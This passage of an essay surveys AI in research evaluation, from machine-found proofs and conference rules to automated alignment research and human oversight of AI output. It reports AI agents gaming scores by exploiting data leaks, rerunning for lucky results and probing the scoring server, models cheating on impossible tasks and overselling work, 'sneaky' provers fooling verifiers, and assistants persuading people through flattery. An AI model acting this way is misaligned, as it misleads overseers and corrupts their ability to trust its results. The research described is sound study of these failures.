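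M. Levent Doğan, whose reply appears beside Nguyen's, agrees that understanding is the aim but blames mathematicians for rewarding publications instead. Universities have long judged people by their publication lists, he argues, so it would be strange to blame machines for becoming good at producing papers. He also questions why anyone should expect AI to become extremely good at proving theorems without improving at the rest of the work.

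That improvement might come from explanations. In August 2026 OpenAI released solutions to ten problems whose main results had not been improved for at least a decade. Each solution cost under $2,000. The release included a document in which the model reconstructed how each proof had come together (Willison, 2026). Henry Yuen, a computer scientist, received a document of this kind about a problem he had partly solved in 2016. The problem is to determine how fast the chance of winning falls when two players, who share quantum particles but can't talk, play many copies of a game at once. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumes that the Lean-checked proof is correct but says he will need time to digest it. He calls the document "interesting but opaque".

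That is one expert's first impression, and it is weak evidence of what a model could write if trained to explain. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promises better exposition in future releases. To train for this, a developer would need a way to score explanations.

### A theorem and its consequences

Explanation can matter to people who have no interest in mathematics. Lattice cryptography protects secrets with geometric problems in hundreds of dimensions. Two new US standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, rely on it to withstand quantum computers. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on results that one of its models had found. One describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. The proofs are machine-checked (The Record, *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers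 say*, December 2026).

The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. This means the work grows much more slowly with the problem size *n* than cryptographers would like, but the growth rate alone doesn't determine whether a particular key is safe. Suppose one algorithm takes *n*<sup>log₂ *n*</sup> steps and another takes the square root of that number. Both are quasi-polynomial. When *n* is 1,024, a machine that does a billion steps a second would need 40 trillion years to run the first, which takes 2<sup>100</sup> steps, and 13 days to run the second, which takes 2<sup>50</sup>.

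A bank that uses ML-KEM needs to know which of these cases it is in and whether the theorem applies to its system. A panel of cryptographers answered in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026). They found that the attack does not break either standard, but they expected it to improve and advised organisations to keep moving to the new systems.

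Researchers could turn some of that assessment into a calculation by counting the steps that the attack would need against a key of standard size, and Lean could check the count. But the forecast that the attack will improve is based on experience of how earlier attacks developed, and the advice also depends on how much risk an organisation can bear.

### Asking authors to explain

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, will require each 2027 submission to include a video in which an author explains the work, as evidence that authors understand their own papers. *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The rules, which are experimental, also limit authors to five submissions each and make all submissions public, with the authors' names attached. Authors and reviewers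 may both use AI.

The limit and the publicity give authors more to lose by submitting work they can't defend, but they did not keep the number of submissions down. The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice as many as in earlier editions. If each video lasted ten minutes, watching them all would take about 280 hours.

A video is also a fairly weak test, because an author can read out a script that a model wrote. An examiner who can interrupt learns much more, because an author who has only memorised an outline will struggle to explain, for example, what goes wrong if the third assumption is dropped. In *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes a similar proposal for hiring. A group of theory faculty want committees to consider at most three works that a candidate has produced since July 2026, along with any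 earlier works, and to test how well the candidate understands them. This would take more time per person, but a department interviews far fewer people than a conference reviews.

Neither rule measures whether the paper explains anything to its readers. An author might understand a proof perfectly and write it up badly, as Thurston thought he had done with foliations.

### Testing the readers

One way to test an explanation is to see what people can do after reading it. Mejía-Ramos and colleagues (2012), in *An Assessment Model for Proof Comprehension in Undergraduate Mathematics*, sort the possible questions into seven types. Some concern single steps and others the proof as a whole. Take Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, which multiplies together all the primes on any list and adds 1. An examiner could ask:

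- Why does no prime on the list divide the new number?
- Is the new number always prime? (No. The primes up to 13 give 30,031, which is 59 × 509.)
- How could the argument be adapted to show that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4?

A program can mark the second question, and with some preparation it could mark versions of the others. Somebody still has to choose questions that reveal understanding, but nobody has to judge the explanation itself, which is an advantage because such judgments can mislead. In *Multimedia Resources Designed to Support Learning from Written Proofs*, Somali Roy, Matthew Inglis and Lara Alcock (2017) tested a format that looked more helpful than an ordinary written proof. Some students read the ordinary proof, while others saw it with spoken commentary and animations that showed how the lines were connected. The two groups did about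 equally well immediately afterwards, but the students given the extra help remembered less later. Eye-tracking suggested that they made less effort when the commentary wasn't playing.

Tests like this need about 64 readers in each group to reliably detect a difference of half a standard deviation. If each reader spends two hours, comparing two groups takes about 256 hours. That is practical for a school textbook, but few people have the background to follow the local smoothing proof, and those who do could spend the time working out the ideas themselves.

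A weaker AI model could stand in for the readers. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi et al., 2022) does something similar, scoring explanations of a model's decisions by how much they help a second model predict those decisions in new cases without explanations. For a proof, the second model could read an explanation and then attempt related problems. A developer could run that test thousands of times. But models and people may learn from different things, so a text that helps a model might be useless to a student.

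A related method trains models to write solutions that are easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, used grade-school mathematics problems and repeated three steps:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A much larger model, the prover, learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
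3. A "sneaky" version of the prover learns to write wrong solutions that the verifier accepts, and these go into the verifier's next round of training.

As training went on, the verifier became harder to fool. Human judges with limited time became more accurate at assessing the helpful prover's solutions, but worse at assessing the sneaky ones. Training only for correct answers had made solutions harder for people to judge. However, the model trained for easy checking solved fewer problems than one trained only to be correct, a drop that researchers call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes to avoid this drop by splitting the task between two models. One solves the problem, and the other rewrites the solution to be easier to check without changing the answer.

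Being easy to check doesn't make something a good explanation. Lean's kernel is about as simple as a verifier can be, and it can check all 13 million lines of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but a student wants a few ideas that make the other lines unsurprising. Rewarding explanations for what readers can do after reading them comes closer to encouraging that, provided the writer hasn't seen the test questions. A writer who has seen them can include the answers or leave out whatever the test doesn't cover, and such omissions can make an explanation misleading even if every sentence in it is true.

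Fixed questions also can't test a reader's ability to think of new ones, which is part of what the medallists fear losing. The growth of a field would eventually show it. But it took a couple of years before Thurston's colleagues stopped working on foliations, and a developer who has to wait that long for a score can't use it to train a model.

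## Can research be automated through the parts that can be scored?

Some research problems are outcome-gradable, meaning that an automatic score measures progress on them. For example, someone with a new way of training a language model can try it, run a test and compare the result with the old method's within hours. An AI agent can do the same without asking anyone whether its idea was good.

AI alignment researchers have a particular reason to hope that much of their work can be automated this way. AI systems already help build their more capable successors, while human alignment researchers are scarce and slow by comparison. If agents could do alignment research as well, safety work might keep pace, but someone would have to be able to tell whether the agents' research is any good.

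### Three ways to judge research

Carlsmith sorts research by how people tell good work from bad. He calls one kind "number go up". For example, a team training a model to predict text from the internet can measure its prediction error, and a change that reduces the error is an improvement. Much of the work on making AI more capable is of this kind, as is some alignment work, such as reducing how often a model flatters its users.

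Normal science, such as physics or biology, is harder to evaluate because no single number shows whether an experiment was worth running or what its result means. Carlsmith still trusts evaluation in these fields because they have made clear progress that experts agree on. He credits experiments, which can contradict a wrong interpretation, and formal methods such as mathematics. Fields that lack one or the other seem to him to do worse. For example, neuroscientists have limited access to the brain, and economists often can't run controlled experiments.

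In conceptual research, people argue about a question and come to a view, but no later event shows whether they were right. Carlsmith's examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates. He thinks human judgment is somewhat informative in these fields, but he trusts it much less there because disagreement is so widespread and persistent. Parts of alignment research are conceptual, such as working out how a future system might go wrong or making the overall case that a system is safe.

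This ranking is based on how hard research is to evaluate, so conceptual work isn't necessarily the hardest for machines to do. Carlsmith finds current models decent at philosophy, and philosophical work doesn't have to wait for experiments. The worry is that nobody could tell a model's excellent arguments from its merely persuasive ones. Research can also become easier to evaluate over time. For example, claims about AI systems that deceive their trainers were once purely theoretical, but researchers can now test some of them on real models.

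Leike draws a related distinction in "Crisp and fuzzy tasks", a November 2024 essay in his newsletter, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) adopts his terms. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on the answer. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. Anyone can see whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't say exactly how they know. Bowkis and colleagues focus on fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, by which they mean that human judgment of the results is systematically flawed.

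Carlsmith's categories describe kinds of research, while crisp and fuzzy describe tasks, and a single project usually includes both kinds of task. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour writes code that either runs or doesn't, but it also decides which behaviours to look for, how to read an ambiguous conversation and which results to report. So a project that aims to raise a score can still involve many fuzzy decisions.

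### Nine agents and one number

Anthropic has tested automated research on a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to train AI systems more capable than themselves, using feedback that contains mistakes. Researchers simulate this by training a stronger model, the student, on examples labeled by a weaker model, the teacher. Ideally, the student learns the intended task without copying the teacher's errors.

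The score is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (best possible score − teacher's score).

The best possible score is the strong model's score when it learns from correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the strong model reaches 80 percent with correct labels. If the strong model reaches only 65 percent with the teacher's labels, the PGR is 5/20, or 0.25.

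Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested AI agents on this problem in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026). The models had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The team then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own workspace, and all nine shared a forum, a store of code and a server that returned a PGR for any predictions they submitted. The agents reached a PGR of 0.97 after five days, working 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

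The agents had several advantages over the two researchers. If the researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. They were also tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. And because the agents could submit as often as they liked, they could keep whatever happened to do well on the test used to judge them, so 0.97 is probably too high. Still, the gap is very large, and agents can supply extra hours cheaply.

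Many of the agents' methods were simple. One, which reached 0.68, trained the student first on the half of the examples that the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them. Another, which reached 0.93, used the fact that a verdict on two answers shouldn't depend on their order. Part of its training rewarded the student for confident verdicts that stayed the same when the answers were swapped, which requires no labels. Agents succeeded in several directions that the researchers had expected to fail. Wen and colleagues also say that understanding and checking the methods took them far less time than coming up with them would have, as the asymmetry premise predicts.

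A little human framing helped the agents. Each started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using tools that examine a model's internal workings or giving some examples more weight. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human PGR, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). More guidance than this made the agents do worse. Having to follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing stopped them from trying a small experiment before committing to a large one, and a large pool of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance also worsened their results.

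### What the number missed

The researchers then tried the two best methods on new data. The agents' best method scored 0.94 on judging mathematics and 0.47 on judging code, which was still double the human result. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on code. That method relied on what the strong model could already do without training, and the model was much weaker at judging code.

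Wen and colleagues also tested one of the top methods in Anthropic's own training system, with the much larger Claude Sonnet 4. It improved the result by half a point, which could be due to chance. They suspect their setup was too simple, since they tried only one crude way of asking the model for its opinion. But they also say that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with.

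Agents also tried to game the score. Some found patterns in the data that revealed the answers, so they could score well while ignoring the teacher. Others repeated a run many times and kept the luckiest result, or used the scoring server to work out correct answers. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and when they changed the set-up to prevent them, the agents found others. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught. It concludes that automated research needs scoring the agents can't tamper with, and people who inspect the methods as well as the results.

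That adds to the work left to humans, because someone has to read how the agent got its score. A PGR of 0.97 looks the same whether the agent found a better training method or a leak in the data. Anthropic expects the bottleneck in alignment research to move from having ideas to evaluating them. It also says it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, and that most alignment problems are much less neat.

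### Ten failures that already had tests

Many known faults in AI models already have public tests, which makes them natural targets for the same approach. In a follow-up paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner set agents to work on ten of these faults, including deception, flattery, invented facts and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a better way to train a small model. They could not copy behaviour from a stronger model, and each attempt had about 30 minutes on one chip.

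Each fault had three to five tests. For each test, the researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect result a method closed, then took the geometric mean of these shares as the score. A method that closes 90 percent of the gap on two tests and none on a third scores zero, although its ordinary average is 60 percent. This rule makes it harder to succeed by exploiting a single weak test. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

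The agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large, and nearly all held when another AI system probed the models in open-ended conversations. When agents optimised against only one test, the improvement did not carry over in this way.

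Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety research also proposed methods, spending up to eight hours on each. For each of the seven faults that people submitted ideas for, the agents found a method that beat the best human one, in 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap, averaged over several runs, while the proposals of six researchers averaged 20 percent. However, Anthropic puts the agents' best method only 20 percent ahead of the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure was the best of about 150 noisy attempts.

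They also tested whether agents do better when they start from a researcher's idea. Thirty runs that started from one performed about as well as thirty that didn't. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either, although vague suggestions had helped in April. One possible reason is that the August agents began with a shared survey of earlier research, which may already have given them enough ideas to choose from.

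People still chose the ten faults and the tests, reading about 25 examples and 25 model answers before accepting each test. They also decided which abilities a method must not damage, but the check for damage was coarse. The models became worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases, and in five of them the score fell by between 9.5 and 12 points. Every method still passed because, with a few hundred questions, the check could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

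A monitoring model flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4 percent) as attempts to cheat. In two-thirds of these, the agent reran the same method, hoping to get a better score by chance. None of the 39 was the method reported for any fault. The monitor read the agents' written reasoning, where they often stated what they were doing. Chen and colleagues warn that agents that tried harder to hide their cheating might escape detection.

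The production result was also better than in April. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for 60 hours on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. The best of more than 50 attempts closed 65 percent of the gap with about 2,400 training examples. The released model, after Anthropic's full training, stood at 72 percent. Both figures come from an automated audit whose score the agent was trying to improve. They show that an agent can raise that score with few training examples, but they are weaker evidence about how the model would behave in use.

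### The argument that scores are not enough

Bowkis and colleagues work at the UK's AI Security Institute. They accept that agents can raise scores, and argue that automated alignment research could still end in disaster even if no agent sabotages it. Their argument has five premises:

1. Before releasing a new AI system, developers need an overall safety assessment. This is an estimate of how likely the system is to be free of scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of a hidden goal. The estimate has to be accurate as well as reassuring.
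2. Making the estimate involves fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. Nobody can safely release a dangerous system to see what it does, so researchers study proxies, such as honesty tests and weaker models, and then judge what the results show about the real system. They also have to combine many findings that may share the same flaws.
3. Human judgment is systematically flawed on these tasks, so agents that learn from it will make errors that people don't notice.
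4. These errors will be harder to catch in research by AI than in research by people.
5. In most fields, later work exposes mistakes. Here, a mistaken assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

They conclude that agents must do these fuzzy tasks reliably the first time, and that training them on human approval won't achieve this.

The April experiment illustrates the second premise well. We can measure whether the student recovered 97 percent of the gap, but it takes judgment to decide whether a small model teaching a somewhat larger one is relevant to people supervising a system far more capable than themselves. The experiment might be irrelevant even if the student had recovered the whole gap.

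The third premise has less direct support. Bowkis and colleagues point to examples from the history of science, such as the ether, a substance that 19th-century physicists widely believed carried light waves. Physicists gave it up only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. This shows that experts can share a mistake for decades, but not how often alignment researchers misjudge their evidence, or that they err towards calling dangerous systems safe. The direction matters because wrongly calling a safe system dangerous would only delay it.

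The fourth premise gives a reason to expect the dangerous direction. If training rewards agents for research that reviewers approve, it removes only the errors reviewers notice. Agents can also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving a secret test a file name that reveals to the model that it is being tested. Agents with the same training will tend to repeat each other's mistakes, and they can produce far more work than reviewers have time to read.

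Some evidence of this already exists. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test of impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems that oversell their work and play down problems, mostly on larger and harder tasks. Bowkis and colleagues grant that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, so the premise is mainly a forecast about harder work.

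How much the fifth premise matters depends on whether failures come gradually. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike says Anthropic saw models misbehave when they acted as agents, added some simple training data, and almost eliminated the problem from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. He says this ordinary trial and error was possible because people can still read and understand what the models produce, and he expects many current methods to fail in the same way once people can't.

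### Five findings, or one finding five times

Combining evidence can go wrong even if every finding is correct. Suppose researchers start with even odds that a system is safe rather than scheming. They get five reassuring findings, each three times as likely if the system is safe as if it is scheming. If the findings are independent, the researchers can multiply, and the odds become 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 243 to 1 in favour of safety, which leaves about a 0.4 percent chance of scheming. If the findings are fully dependent, so that the first one guarantees the other four, the odds are only 3 to 1, and the chance of scheming is 25 percent.

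Real findings usually lie somewhere in between. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all assume the same theory of how AI models behave. Suppose there is one chance in ten that such a theory is wrong, and that if it is, a scheming system passes every test as often as a safe one. After *n* findings, the odds in favour of safety are

1 ÷ (0.9/3<sup>*n*</sup> + 0.1).

| Reassuring findings | Independent | One chance in ten of a shared flaw | Fully dependent |
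|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| 5 | 243 to 1 | 9.6 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| 10 | 59,049 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 3 to 1 |

A modest doubt about the shared theory removes most of the apparent certainty. The odds can never exceed 10 to 1, however many papers the agents write, because more findings of the same kind don't test whether the theory is true. One further finding of the same strength that doesn't depend on the theory would raise the odds from 9.6 to 1 to about 29 to 1. This matters for automated research because agents can produce the hundredth paper of one kind with very little effort.

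A reviewer who checked the five papers one at a time would find nothing wrong with any of them. The composition premise fails here because of how the papers relate. Some relations are easy to spot, such as two papers using the same technique, but a group of papers can depend on each other even when no two of them do. Researchers could base the assessment on a few key papers instead, but then they would have to trust whoever picked them.

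Splitting the assessment into smaller questions doesn't remove the judgment either. One smaller question might be how much an experiment on a deliberately corrupted model shows about the new system, and experts may disagree about that too. Debate and recursive decomposition also depend on the answers being easy to recombine, and probabilities with shared flaws are not. Bowkis and colleagues still think splitting is useful if people judge the smaller questions better than the large one, but they consider how often this happens an open question.

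### Two replies

Carlsmith proposes using the research that people can evaluate to improve how they evaluate the rest. Developers would first automate empirical alignment research, which he thinks is about as easy to judge as other experimental science. They would then have agents run huge numbers of experiments on methods of evaluation. Some of these methods help people judge a piece of work. Others examine the system that produced it, by looking at its internal workings or studying how its behaviour carries over from tasks people can check to tasks they can't. People often judge each other in this second way, as when they trust a colleague's result partly because they know she was trying to get it right.

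Anthropic has a similar idea for weak-to-strong supervision. If agents found methods that worked across many fields, developers could use those methods to train other agents to judge fuzzy work, such as research plans.

The approach is weakest where it moves from questions with known answers to questions without them. An evaluation method might do well on every question where researchers can check it and still fail on the safety assessment. Carlsmith admits that such experiments are harder to run in fields like philosophy, where there is less agreement on what good work is. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two partial tests. Laypeople could use a method to judge work that is hard for them to assess but easy for experts, who would then check their judgments. Or agents could continue from the notes of a research project that ended after their training data did, so researchers would know the outcome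 but the agents would not. Success on both tests would be encouraging, though neither involves a question that is too hard for everyone.

Leike doubts that fuzzy tasks are such an obstacle. He concedes that Anthropic has made little progress on the hard ones, despite working on them for much of 2025. But he says researchers have found ways to measure progress in many areas of alignment and spend only a very small fraction of their time on decisions based on taste. He thinks agents without taste could try many things, filter the findings and replicate the most interesting ones several times. When a commenter objected that researchers make fuzzy decisions throughout their work, including what to plot and which patterns to mention, Leike answered that most of these decisions arguably don't matter much. He also expects people to keep evaluating the important results for some time, which would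 let them notice and correct for shared errors.

He is probably right about most of these decisions, since a badly chosen plot rarely changes what a paper shows. But time spent is a poor guide to value. The maintainer needs only two minutes to see that a patch fixes the wrong thing, and somebody has to know which few decisions matter. Repeating a result, like voting on an answer, guards against luck but not against a blind spot that all the agents share, so having different models or people repeat the work would help more. Another commenter doubted that PGR measures what is hard about supervising a more capable system.

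### More hypotheses than anyone can test

Scientists in other fields already report that AI has moved their bottleneck. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who said AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that about 44 percent said their main bottleneck had shifted over the past two years to later stages of research, such as running physical experiments and collecting data. Forty-one percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

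Among scientists who save time with AI, 89 percent spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking the output, and 46 percent spend more than a quarter. These are the scientists' own estimates. The survey recruited them through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI, and many of its authors work for Google, which sells AI.

Usage records suggest that people check AI work more often when the task takes more expertise. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study of 1,819 academic scientists, found that the scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its work after about a third of their requests. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed more scientific expertise.

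Checking takes more work in some fields than in others. A program can check a formal proof, but somebody has to make a protein and test it in a living system to find out whether it does what a model predicts. In such fields, checking a prediction means running an experiment. Gamble (2026) reports in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that about a third of survey respondents in the physical sciences and engineering named experiments or data collection as their constraint, compared with nearly a quarter of all respondents.

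A laboratory that can run 20 experiments a year and has 200 plausible hypotheses must choose which to test. Codreanu told Gamble that AI could help by scoring each hypothesis for feasibility, novelty and expected value. The hard part, Gamble writes, is deciding what to optimise for, since one hypothesis may be easy to test but add little, while another is expensive and uncertain but could matter far more. The survey didn't measure how good the waiting hypotheses are, but about half of the scientists said that AI encourages safer projects in their own work. A laboratory that ranked its backlog by ease of testing would push its scientists further towards safer projects.

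## Can the checkable parts be done by a system that does not model people?

Some safety researchers would like to keep information about people out of an AI system, to stop it from learning what merely looks good to its reviewers. The system would do only the checkable parts of a task, and people would judge the results. This would work only if someone could specify those parts without describing people, and if people's judgments of the results were reliable.

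### Studying for the audit

A human model is a part of an AI system that represents what people think, want or will approve of. Kumar and Garrabrant, who argued in 2019 for systems that do not model people, give as one example a model that accurately predicts whether people will say yes or no to a described outcome. They distinguish what people would want on reflection from the procedures people use to judge what they want, such as reading a plan and approving it.

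Suppose the government tests its transit-design system on data from invented cities. The plans look sensible and come with supporting figures and arguments. If the system models track, vehicles and travel times but not officials, a plan that impresses officials probably does so because it is good. But if the system also models what impresses officials, the plan may impress them because the system designed it to.

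Suppose half of a system's plans are good, and officials approve 90 percent of the good ones and 10 percent of the bad ones. Then 90 percent of approved plans are good. If the system can predict approval and presents its bad plans so well that officials approve 60 percent of them, that share falls to 60 percent, even though the officials examine the plans just as carefully. Kumar and Garrabrant describe this as a loss of independent audits and compare it to an exam, where a high mark shows less about a student's knowledge if the student studied past papers instead of the subject.

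This argument is about what approval shows, but a government also cares how good the plans are to begin with. A system that understands people might plan better for passengers. If this raised the share of good plans from 50 to 80 percent, an approved plan would be good 86 percent of the time, even with the weaker audit. But officials couldn't learn from their own examination that the plans had improved.

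Removing human models would not make the audit fully independent. When officials reject a strange plan, engineers change the system and try again. After enough rounds, they may end up with a version whose faults officials can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimisation, and think it is weaker than optimisation during training, where a model of human approval can influence the system far more often. Twenty yes-or-no verdicts from officials carry at most 20 bits of information, while a million verdicts during training can carry up to a million bits.

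They also worry about ordinary programming errors. A mistake that reverses a system's goal is probably less harmful when the goal concerns abstract puzzles than when it concerns human preferences.

### Taking the people out of the task

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that it is hard to specify useful tasks without referring to people, and that written specifications usually leave out things people care about. Developers often deal with this by letting the machine infer what they meant, but then the machine has to model people. Even if a machine could prove any theorem, it would still be unclear how to use it to make life better.

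Abstract tasks also leak information about the people who set them. A transit specification that gives step height and peak hours hints at how long people's legs are and when they work. A collection of puzzles shows what its authors find interesting, and a set of engineering problems shows what technology they already have. A system that learns these things is still far from knowing which plans a particular group of officials will approve, so a small leak may do little harm to the audit. But a task reveals more about people the more closely it fits their needs.

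Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that a system with little information about what people want will be limited to narrow jobs unless people supply the rest. Each bit of this information halves the range of behaviours the system might choose from. Picking the right design out of a million takes about 20 bits, and the most useful systems need far more because people want so many things.

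### Ten bits at the interface

People can supply some of this information by choosing among finished designs. Choosing one of *n* designs conveys at most log<sub>2</sub>(*n*) bits, or about 10 bits for 1,000 designs, while a page of instructions can convey thousands. The system receives those 10 bits only if it learns which design was chosen, in which case 100 such choices by officials could give it up to about 1,000 bits.

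A choice that conveys little information can still strongly favour designs that look good. Suppose a design's appeal is its true quality plus something misleading, such as a handsome map, and the two are independent and follow bell curves of equal width. On average, the most appealing of 1,000 designs is about 2.3 standard deviations better than a typical one, so the choice was worth making. But its misleading appeal is also about 2.3 standard deviations above average, so officials who take its appeal at face value will think it is twice as far above average as it is. This is a mild case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops tracking its target once people optimise it hard.

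Rare faults can make it dangerous to choose from many designs. Suppose one design in 1,000 has a disastrous hidden fault that also makes it look better than all the others, perhaps because it leaves out an expensive safety feature that nobody thought to check. Officials would have about a 1 percent chance of picking such a design from 10 options, and about a 63 percent chance from 1,000. A system that does not model people would produce such designs only by accident, while one that could predict the officials' reactions might produce many of them.

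### Judging what one could not have produced

How much this matters depends on how well people judge AI output, and recent experiments are discouraging. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave participants 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability. People in an earlier test got only 47 percent of them right, slightly worse than guessing. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant and could change their answers. In the opening conversations, the assistant always argued for the right answer with some participants and for the wrong one with others.

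Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to trust the helpful assistant more, following it 67 percent of the time and the unhelpful one 21 percent. Without that feedback, the unhelpful assistant persuaded people 48 percent of the time and the helpful one 38 percent, and Jones and colleagues conclude that an assistant's record made no difference. Assistants that argued for the truth had an advantage only when participants were already confident of their answer. Flattery was the tactic most associated with successful persuasion.

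Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave found a similar pattern with puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. According to Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), they ran three experiments with more than 1,300 participants, some of whom could consult a chatbot that the researchers had set to give wrong answers some of the time. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that people working alone were right about 46 percent of the time, while those with the chatbot were right 71 percent of the time when it was right and 31 percent when it was wrong. In the first experiment, participants who opened the chat followed about 80 percent of its wrong answers. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even when its advice was wrong.

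*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that wrong AI advice made people less willing to withhold an answer, even when they had an incentive to be accurate. The study used questions chosen so that the AI was almost always wrong, so its results may not apply to an assistant that is usually right.

Expertise helps, but expert reviewers can still miss more than half of an AI system's errors. *EduPanel* (2026) tested experts who reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. They caught 44 percent of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10 percent of the correct assessments. If 10 percent of assessments were wrong before this review, about 6.5 percent of those that passed it would still be wrong. The experts also didn't always change their own scores when they noticed an error. They revised 21 percent of their ratings where the AI was wrong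 and 17 percent where it was right.

On more open-ended work, experts may not agree about what is good. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026) compared research plans written by AI agents with and without an extra set of written skills. The reliability coefficient for the experts' overall scores was negative, so scores for the same plan differed at least as much as scores for different plans. The plans may have been of similar quality, or the raters may have needed more training, but a government couldn't rely on scores like these to pick the best plan. Reviewers can also reward the wrong features. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators of chatbot answers tended to treat dense writing and many references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible.

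Showing reviewers more of the AI's reasoning can make them too trusting. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people who checked facts with an AI assistant relied on it too much when they saw its verdict with either its evidence and reasoning or its stated confidence. But deferring to the AI is sometimes the better choice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, people working with an AI were less accurate than the AI alone in most conditions, partly because they overruled it when it was right.

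Most of these experiments used assistants that were wrong far more often than a good current model would be, and many participants weren't experts. Shaw and Nave also found that people overrode bad advice much more often when they had both immediate feedback and an incentive to be accurate. But feedback is hardest to provide at the interface, because a program that could quickly tell officials whether they had chosen the right plan could have chosen the plan itself.

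### A judge that learned from people

Human judgment is slow and often unreliable, so developers have good reasons to replace the person at the interface with a model that predicts what people would decide. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes how to validate such a model. Experts first refine their standards until they apply them consistently, and then developers test whether the model reproduces the experts' decisions on new cases. The target is an F1 score above 0.70. A model would score 0.70 if 70 percent of its positive verdicts were right and it found 70 percent of the cases experts had marked positive.

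A judge that passes this test is a human model, and nearly the same one that Kumar and Garrabrant gave as an example. If developers train the design system on the judge's verdicts, as they do with rubric rewards when a model applies the criteria, the system learns about human approval during training. The government can then either keep people at the interface, who are slow and easily misled, or automate their judgment and lose much of the independence it wanted from the audit.

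Better agreement with people doesn't solve this, because a judge that predicted officials perfectly would also approve every bad plan that fooled them. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) reports that its automated judge matched the majority of human reviewers in 83.3 percent of cases, but warns that agreement on a score "does not settle whether a metric captures the intended construct".

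Developers can ease the dilemma by keeping the judge out of training and using it only on finished designs. The system would then learn nothing from the judge directly, although engineers who kept revising the system after poor results would reintroduce some of the outer-loop pressure. Developers could also train the judge on outcomes, such as how many people used earlier tram lines. That judge would still model people, but passengers rather than the officials who examine the plan.

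### Oversight needs human models too

Shah's main reply is that avoiding human models removes a safeguard as well as a danger. In a 2021 conversation with Garrabrant, he first argued that what a system learns about people depends mostly on its task. A physics system would learn little about people even if they helped train it, while a marketing system would learn a lot.

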